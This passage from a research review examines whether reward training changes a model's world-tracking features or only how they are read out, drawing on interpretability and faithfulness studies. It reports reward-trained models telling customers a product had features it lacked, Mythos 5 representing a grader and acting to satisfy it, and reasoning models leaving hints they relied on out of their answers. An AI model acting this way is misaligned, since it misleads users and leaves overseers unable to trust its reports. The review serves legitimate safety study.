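He and colleagues then tested whether the models could support planning from scratch. MuZero normally searches with the help of a learned guide to promising moves. When they removed both this guide and the learned estimates of final positions, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search did much better when they replaced the learned model with the game's real rules.

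This is what we would expect if the model had learned only what its usual moves required, like the grid model whose error mattered only under an unusual policy. But a model trained to predict the screen might also do badly on unfamiliar moves, because it had seen few examples of them. He and colleagues suggested comparing the two kinds of model but did not do so.

The measure was also the error in predicted reward, which shows that the model predicted payoffs unreliably but does not show that its features ignored everything else. Value was not held equal, so the result does not distinguish features that track payoffs from features that track the world.

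### Does variety explain the pattern?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the last 20% of each level. That agent could find coins anywhere.

A simplified calculation shows why rare exceptions matter. Suppose that the critic has to forecast the reward when the agent reaches the end wall, and that the coin is worth 10 points and its absence 0. If the coin is always there, a critic that cannot see coins makes no error by forecasting 10. If it is missing 2% of the time, the best single forecast is 9.8, and the average squared error is

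0.98 × 0.2² + 0.02 × 9.8² = 1.96

A critic that can see the coin avoids this error, so separating the two cases now lowers the loss that gradient descent minimizes. Dalla Riva's theorem gives the same figure, because multiplying the two probabilities by the squared difference in payoff gives 0.98 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.96.

More variety in the training levels helps only if some levels separate the reward from its usual cue. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels and still ignored the coin, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

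Agents can keep relying on a simple cue even when training includes exceptions to it. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed in a region around the top right corner, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to study whether training can focus on the levels where an agent scores furthest below the best possible score, instead of leaving it to chance how often the agent meets rare exceptions.

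Variety could also explain some of the other results. AlphaZero plays an opponent that keeps improving, and the Sokoban agent trains on too many puzzles to rely on a memorised list of moves. MuZero's model, by contrast, learns from what its current policy tends to do and is least accurate about everything else. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) studies how a drive to explore affects an agent's learned world model. Such a drive could widen the agent's range of experience without changing the task.

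The corridor experiment shows that variety is not always necessary. It had only two versions of the corridor and one goal, yet the best networks recorded nearly everything about their position and the treasure. They needed the information from the sign later, and they needed their position because the treasure's value depended on how far away it was.

Some of the contrast may also come from what the researchers measured. The results that seem to favour payoff-tracking mostly concern outputs, such as MuZero's predicted rewards and the CoinRun agent's choice of route, while those that seem to favour world-tracking come mostly from hidden activations. A CoinRun agent that ignores coins could still encode them, and AlphaZero could represent threats in detail yet play badly if the rules changed.

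None of these studies isolated the effect of variety. To do that, researchers would have to train identical networks on one goal or many, with few or many kinds of level, and then probe all of them on situations that have the same value and the same best move. In CoinRun, for example, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels changes where the agent runs, but we don't know whether it creates a coin feature or only connects an existing one to the agent's choice of action.

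## What does reward training do to a language model's features?

The CoinRun agent learned its features and its behaviour from the same reward. A language model already has many features from pretraining when reward training starts, so researchers can compare it before and after to help determine whether reward creates features or connects existing ones to behaviour.

### What next-word prediction leaves behind

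Some of the best evidence that text prediction produces world-tracking features comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board. Non-linear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the network's predictions changed accordingly.

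*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes did poorly. They were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the network encodes it as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can mean "black" throughout the game. Linear probes worked well with the new labels, so the network does encode the board, but in the terms that matter for choosing a legal move.

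In the fitness-beats-truth theorem, Truth loses because it keeps only the most probable state, called the MAP estimate. A network trained on log loss would also do worse if it kept only this estimate. Suppose a source of letters is in one of three equally likely hidden states and never leaves it. State 1 prints A 80% of the time and B or C 10% of the time each, while states 2 and 3 favour B and C respectively by the same margin. The probability of state 1 is 97% after the letters AA and 88% after AAB. The MAP estimate is state 1 in both cases, but the chance that the next letter is A falls from 78% to 71%. A network that stored only the MAP estimate would have to make the same forecast both times, which would increase its average log loss.

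An earlier paper by Shai and others, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), tested whether trained networks keep the full posterior. With three hidden states, the posterior is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. For the process they studied, which also moves between its hidden states, the points for all possible texts form a fractal. A linear projection of the transformer's final activations closely reproduced this fractal, whereas a network that kept only MAP estimates would have produced three clusters.

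The expected payoff that Fitness-only uses, Σ f(w) P(w | x), is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities. If the activations contain the posterior in linear form, a linear readout can compute the expected payoff for any payoff function. Reward training could then teach the network a new payoff function without changing its encoding.

Other experiments suggest that pretraining often produces something less coherent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys through New York. The models almost always gave legal turns, but their answers implied a street map full of impossible streets, and the models handled detours badly.

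*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper from the same group, fine-tunes a model many times on small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on the state of the world, then examines how the model extends each dataset to new inputs. In Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike. Models trained on planetary orbits did not extend the data in line with Newton's laws, and seemed to use separate shortcuts for each task. Othello models that had to reproduce the board made mistakes, but the incorrect board often had the same legal next moves as the real one.

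These results are compatible with the successful probes, because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use by default when it learns something new. The fine-tuning test measures only that default use. The Othello mistakes resemble payoff-tracking, with the next token in place of reward, because the models were better at preserving distinctions that affected their next prediction than distinctions that didn't.

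### Encoding or readout?

For any layer of a language model, we can write the output on input x as r(e(x)), where e is the encoding up to that layer and r is the readout after it. Reward training replaces these with e′ and r′. One hypothesis is that it mainly changes the encoding, so that the model draws different distinctions between inputs, and another is that it mainly changes the readout, so that the model uses the same distinctions to produce different answers.

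| Test | Mainly the encoding changes | Mainly the readout changes |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a probe from the old model to the new one | It fails | It still works |
| Put old activations into the new model, r′(e(x)) | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
| Put new activations into the old model, r(e′(x)) | New behaviour | Old behaviour |

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because training might rotate a feature into a new direction without losing any information.

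### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward training with seven algorithms. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of numerical scores. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

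They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on the tests, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from reward training were spread almost evenly through the network. If reward changed only a final readout, we might expect them to be concentrated in the last layers. The even spread means that reward training alters weights both before and after any layer we choose. The updates to each weight matrix were also nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. This is less surprising than it sounds, because changing a random 10% of the entries in a large matrix nearly always gives a full-rank change.

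The small number of changed weights may be due more to the training text than to reward. In reward training, a model often learns from answers it has just written, which it already gives a high probability. Supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged in one experiment, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

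Rounding also contributes to the sparsity of weight updates. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02, for example, loses changes smaller than about 0.00008. If each training step moves that weight by 0.000001, about 80 steps in the same direction must accumulate in a more precise copy before the stored weight changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity to this rounding and to the small steps that reward training needs to stay stable. It cites a finding that training entirely in a 32-bit format removes the sparsity.

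*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes the pattern more visible but does not cause it. As evidence, it reports that reward training changes a matrix's "principal" weights, those most important to its strongest directions, less often than chance. This would suggest that training preserves the main structure from pretraining. The effect was stronger among principal weights that were not small, but rounding would tend to produce that result too, because a larger weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes.

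Counting the changed weights therefore cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right. Thousands of changes so small that rounding removes them might not affect any feature, while a few larger ones might connect a feature to a new behaviour.

### Truth and refusal before and after training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared the features of Llama-3.1-8B and other models before and after post-training, the series of stages that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found a truth direction in each model by subtracting its average activations on false statements from its average on true ones.

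The truth direction hardly changed. A probe trained on the original Llama model's activations classified statements as true or false from the assistant's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy across six topics, at most 2.3 percentage points below a probe trained on the assistant's own activations. Adding or subtracting the original model's direction also switched the assistant's true-or-false answers about as well as using the assistant's own direction.

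The direction for refusing a request did change. The table shows how often the assistant refused when Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction on harmful requests or added one on harmless requests.

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant's own | 1% | 100% |
| The original model's | 95% | 8% |

Training preserved the direction for facts about the world but changed the one for the action the model should take. We would expect this if training left world-tracking features intact and rebuilt a payoff-tracking one, although Du and colleagues did not compare prompts with equal rewards. The truth result also comes from short, simple statements, and the lie-detector experiments by von Klinski and colleagues showed that a direction that works in one setting can track something else in another.

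Du and colleagues also moved activations between the models, in a version of the exchange described above. They took activations from a run on a true statement, put them into a run on a false one, and checked whether the answer moved towards "true". Activations from the original model almost always had this effect in the assistant, so the new readout could still use the old encoding of facts. Activations from the assistant often did not have it in the original model, which suggests that post-training had also added representations that the old readout could not use.

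Reward may not have caused all of these changes, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning. A model that had received only supervised fine-tuning also had a refusal direction very different from the original one.

### When claims drift from the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a case in which reward conflicts with telling the truth. The researchers tested Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that this product had the feature.

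| What the assistant's information showed | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's claims still depended on the facts after training, but much less than before. The gap between the top and bottom rows fell from 76 percentage points to 30.

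Liang and colleagues then checked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had merely stopped reporting them. They put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its answer, p, as a measure of belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares p with the claim y that the assistant makes to the customer, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

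The index is 0 when the model's claims perfectly follow its beliefs or perfectly reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when its claims and beliefs are unrelated. Reward training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

This favours the readout hypothesis, because a model cannot answer the multiple-choice question correctly unless its encoding preserves the relevant fact. But the measure of belief is an output in reply to a different prompt, so it does not show that the activations still distinguished the facts while the model was writing its sales pitch. Probing the activations during the pitch would test that.

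### What changes in a reasoning model?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct final answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that the original model can already perform steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that further training teaches it when to use them. This position is close to the readout hypothesis.

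Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, examined the changes in more detail by keeping certain layers of the original model and training a sparse add-on to supply the difference between those layers and the reasoning model's versions. Each feature in the add-on therefore marks a set of inputs on which the computation changed.

About 9% of the features had an obvious connection to reasoning, such as reconsidering an assumption. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. The model's tendency to write "wait" and reconsider depended on about 2.5% of the features, which relied largely on computation already present in the original model. Removing these features from the add-on shortened answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

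This is consistent with a few new components controlling mechanisms the model already had. However, as Hu and colleagues point out, finding a feature in the add-on doesn't tell us whether the original model already represented the situation that activates it. The model in these case studies also learned by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reward-trained model, so reward affected it only indirectly.

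Other researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to separate the features both models share from those only one has. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the original and reasoning models shared most features. Features found only in the reasoning model were more common among those that most strongly suppressed the word "wait". *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces the use of external tools, learned through reward, to a single crosscoder feature.

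### Features that track success

Some features seem to track something like payoff. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for one in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They generated conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then took the next paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from its average activations after it. The resulting direction separates text written before success from text written after it.

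Outside the game, on competition mathematics problems, activations along the direction were higher when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and they dropped just before it changed its approach. Increasing activations along the direction made the model less likely to reconsider, and decreasing them made it more likely.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a different word. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, this rose to 36.2%. The increase also appeared when the word occurred in ordinary sentences, and it was about 25 times as large as the change for words the same copy had not learned to prefer.

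This resembles the test in which the door stays the same and the payoff changes. The word "grapefruit" is the same for every copy of the model, but its activation along the value direction is higher in the copy trained to prefer it. Preference training therefore changed how the model encodes the word, as well as how likely the model is to choose it. The activation rose only when the word appeared in the model's own reply, not in the user's message, so the direction seems to track how well the model's own answer is going.

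The change also affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained copies to use their preferred words as names in programs, the copies wrote fewer explanatory comments, as the original model did when the researchers increased its activations.

Jiang and colleagues did not establish whether the direction comes from pretraining or later training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) provide evidence in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that a similar direction exists before reward training. They trained language models in a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. They rewarded the models for reaching a ruler and punished them for reaching a card index, while receipts were neutral. The results were similar when they swapped the emoji.

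Han's *How's it going?* describes two nearly opposite directions extracted from the trained models, one for moves that led to reward and one for moves that led to punishment. Pushing a model along the punishment direction led it to express uncertainty, refuse requests, backtrack excessively and describe its own state negatively. The directions had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, but in those models they did not respond to the maze's goals.

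Reward training had therefore connected rulers and card indexes to an existing direction. This changes the encoding, because different inputs now activate the direction, but it doesn't require a new feature. The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reward with supervised fine-tuning, so even this change is not specific to reward.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a language model might have such features. If a finished answer earns a reward of 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. A model may already need to estimate that probability to choose its next word well. The paper gives this as a reason to look for value neurons, not as proof that they must exist.

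### Features that track the grader

Reward training can also strengthen a model's representation of where its reward comes from. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report Anthropic published with the model in June 2026, describes an example. Some coding tasks in training used another AI model to score the style of the work. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions, to look for signs that Mythos 5 was representing a grader.

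It found many such signs, mostly in the tasks where the model had the greatest opportunity to exploit the grader. Most of the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed, but some suggested the model was choosing actions to satisfy it. Both kinds became more common as training went on. The translations can be wrong, so Anthropic compared them with separate probes, which also gave higher readings on the same groups of tasks.

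The researchers also pushed the model's activations away from the directions associated with being graded. The model then displayed good conduct less often, for example by announcing that it had followed the user's instructions, and its reward fell. The changes mainly affected how the model presented its work, not the programs it wrote. Anthropic found that the model represented graders little when staff used it for ordinary work.

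A grader is part of the model's situation, so a feature for "a grader will score this" could be world-tracking. It helps the model predict what will earn reward during training, much as the sign in the corridor helped the agent find the treasure. The results suggest that reward can strengthen a feature that tracks the world, not only a signal for how good things are. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released, and did not test whether the feature existed before reward training.

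Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June 2026, reports a related finding. The model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the distinction had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Does more reward training change the answer?

More weights change as reward training continues. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the number rises gradually in models with one billion and four billion weights. We would expect this from rounding, since small steps in a consistent direction eventually add up to enough to change the stored weights.

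In the run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell and then levelled off at about 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 20 times as many steps, still had 86% of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that even this model might be far from fully trained, though they think this is unlikely.

Reward training tends to change a smaller share of the weights in larger models. In one model family, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model and 4.8% in a 70-billion-weight model. But it still changed more than twice as many weights in the larger model, about 3.4 billion compared with 1.5 billion, so the lower percentage does not mean that training could change the larger model's features less.

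The growth of grader awareness in Mythos 5 is the clearest evidence that longer training changes features. It suggests that a model can keep strengthening distinctions relevant to reward long after pretraining. It does not show that the model loses other distinctions in the process, and post-training left Llama's truth direction almost intact.

Researchers could test for such losses by saving copies of a model throughout a long run of reward training and applying the matched-pair test to each one. Probes fitted to each copy should keep separating the pairs if reward training mainly changes the readout, but should become less accurate if it gradually turns the encoding into an interface.

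## Do extracted features and self-reports describe what the network computes?

The fitness-beats-truth theorem doesn't cover researchers' descriptions of a network or a model's reports about itself, but a similar argument might. Feature-extraction methods optimize an objective, and training often scores what a model writes about itself. These objectives and scores may not reward accuracy about what the network computes.

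### The sparse autoencoder's own payoff

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective. In the notation used earlier, training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second term, scaled by λ, penalizes the components' strengths and pushes most of them to zero. Neither term depends on what the network does with the activations afterwards.

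By definition, the set of directions with the lowest possible loss does at least as well on this objective as the set the network uses. The first part of the fitness-beats-truth theorem is also true by definition, so the important question is whether the two sets differ.

The features an autoencoder extracts can differ from those the network uses, even in a simple case. Suppose a chess network has one direction for "king exposed" and another for "rook missing", at right angles, and later layers read them separately. In a position with both problems, each direction is present with strength 1. An autoencoder with these two directions (of length 1) reconstructs the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. If it adds a third direction halfway between them, it can reconstruct the same activations with that component alone, at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder's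 objective is therefore better met by an "exposed king and missing rook" component that the network never uses as a unit. Some newer autoencoders limit the number of active components instead of penalising their strength, but the combined component still has an advantage because it counts as one component instead of two.

The method's objective would favour the combined component whether the chess network had learned from rewards, labels or text. An unfaithful component is therefore not evidence that training on rewards gave the network an interface.

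Korznikov and colleagues tested the objective on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features, although some designs recover many more than others.

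### Readable labels

Researchers also select for readability. Typically, a language model reads the text that activates a component most strongly and writes a label for the component. In a common test called fuzzing, another model reads passages with some words highlighted and uses the label to judge whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the component. A high score means the label predicts when the component is active, but the test doesn't measure what the network uses the component for.

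*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this test to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The scores for trained and random networks were closer in larger models than in the smallest ones. But the components in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

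A label such as "active on the word *bishop*" may be accurate even for a random network, since different words produce different activations there too. But the score doesn't distinguish a simple response to the input from something the network has learned to compute.

Korznikov and colleagues found that other common tests are also easy to pass. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

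| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in a few components | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because training could move its directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline could therefore learn a good deal, so its scores don't show that the directions in ordinary autoencoders are arbitrary.

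### Does the list of features depend on the method?

If an autoencoder found the network's own features, repeating the procedure should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. Autoencoders with 131,000 components, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

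The extracted features also depend on the autoencoder's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some components of a larger autoencoder resemble those of a smaller one, while others capture information that the smaller one missed. It also reports that components can be broken down into further interpretable parts, and concludes that the choice of size is subjective.

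The disagreement between runs is less damaging than it looks from the 30% figure alone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a group, they also tended to occupy the same region of the activation space in every run, so two runs can find the same region but divide it into different features.

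Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. The paper suggests that the predictable part consists mostly of features the autoencoder hasn't learned, along with information that isn't sparse, and that the autoencoder itself introduces most of the unpredictable part.

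### Testing a description by intervening

The strongest evidence for extracted features comes from experiments that use them to predict the effects of interventions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a type of transcoder whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of all later ones. These features replace the parts of a language model that process information at each word, while the attention layers, which move information between words, stay unchanged. They then draw a graph of how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the output.

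Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct shortcut also contributes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this result if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin.

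Ameisen and colleagues used several measures of how faithful such a description is, mostly on a small 18-layer model. The table shows their results.

| Comparison between the description and the real model | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next word when the features replace the original parts | 50% of cases |
| Error in reconstructing the original parts' outputs | 11.5% (21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
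| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity of the changes one layer after an intervention | About 0.8 |

The 50% comes from a difficult set of prompts, because the researchers left out words that the model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

When researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The corrected description then always gives exactly the same output as the model, so this agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. The last two comparisons are better tests because they measure whether changing internal states affects the description and the model in similar ways.

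The description is quite accurate at first, but the discrepancies grow over later layers. Larger sets of features gave better reconstructions and more readable features, but also tended to have worse discrepancies, especially in the size of the changes. The method's payoff therefore improved while its faithfulness, by one measure, declined. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the errors in size arise because their description omits a step that rescales the activations.

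Extracted features can also make a model's mechanism look simpler than it is. In a prompt about capital cities, extracting features layer by layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. Extracting them across layers merged these steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the same reinforcement happens in the model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works.

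Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter beside the right answer, but not how it had recognised 1945 as right.

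Still, a description that predicts interventions is possible, at least for some computations.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A language model can also describe its own computation, and researchers could check such a description for arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another group works on the last digits, and includes a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, turning a 6 and a 9 into a 5. The model combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

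When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes as before.

The addition-table feature is also active in some lists of academic references, where the model can work out a publication year by adding a journal's volume number to the year before its first volume. The researchers tested their description of the feature by replacing the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as their description implied.

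Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of three other models. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by rotating it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a position on a helix has both a height and an angle. The height could represent a number's rough size and the angle its last digit. Even if the accounts conflict, both could be accurate, since the studies examined different models.

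Claude's answer was correct, and its explanation describes a valid way to add, but not the one the network used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, training to predict text written by people who carry the 1 would be enough to explain the mismatch, without any role for reward.

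### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

A reasoning model's written working is also a self-report, but it comes before the answer and may help to produce it. A common test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method and found that, among answers that a hint had changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

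Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The models did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

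The result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young mainly used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Main judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
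| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question data listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for expert opinion can arise when a model writes that a professor favours option B, then argues for B without relying on the professor's view. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition or the model had changed.

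The models mentioned the hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models to choose an option, not to list their influences, so a short answer that leaves out the hint need not be a false report, though Young describes the pattern as systematic suppression. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

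Tests of a model's stated reasoning can miss unfaithful reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. For example, a test can show that a model's account leaves out a cause when a hint changes the answer and the model never mentions it. But if the model does mention the hint, the rest of its account may still be wrong.

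*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks, without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

### What does rewarding the answer do to the reasoning?

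*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for correct final answers gives the same score to a derived answer and a guess that the model then verifies. The paper conjectures that this encourages models to guess and verify.

The same reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning names every influence on the answer, such as a hint that already determined it. Where the answer depends on the reasoning, though, the reward can still favour the parts that help. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results have to be good enough for the next step. Young cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly between tasks.

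Young reports results from Chen and colleagues that fit this account. Rewarding correct outcomes made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young takes this to suggest that such training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning. The low rate alone doesn't establish that, because it could also stay low if the reward doesn't depend on disclosure.

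### Can a model detect a change to its own activations?

A stricter test is for researchers to create an internal state themselves and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought". In some trials, Lindsey then added an activation pattern for a concept such as "dust" and asked whether the model detected anything.

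Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if the report is accurate and meets three other conditions. First, the report must depend on the internal state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may have learned this from text. Second, the model must not infer the state from words it has already written. Third, the model must internally register that it is in the state. A state that only makes the model more likely to write a word such as "dust" doesn't meet this condition. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet the third condition.

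With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from before the reply, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and a researcher could make the answer false by changing that state.

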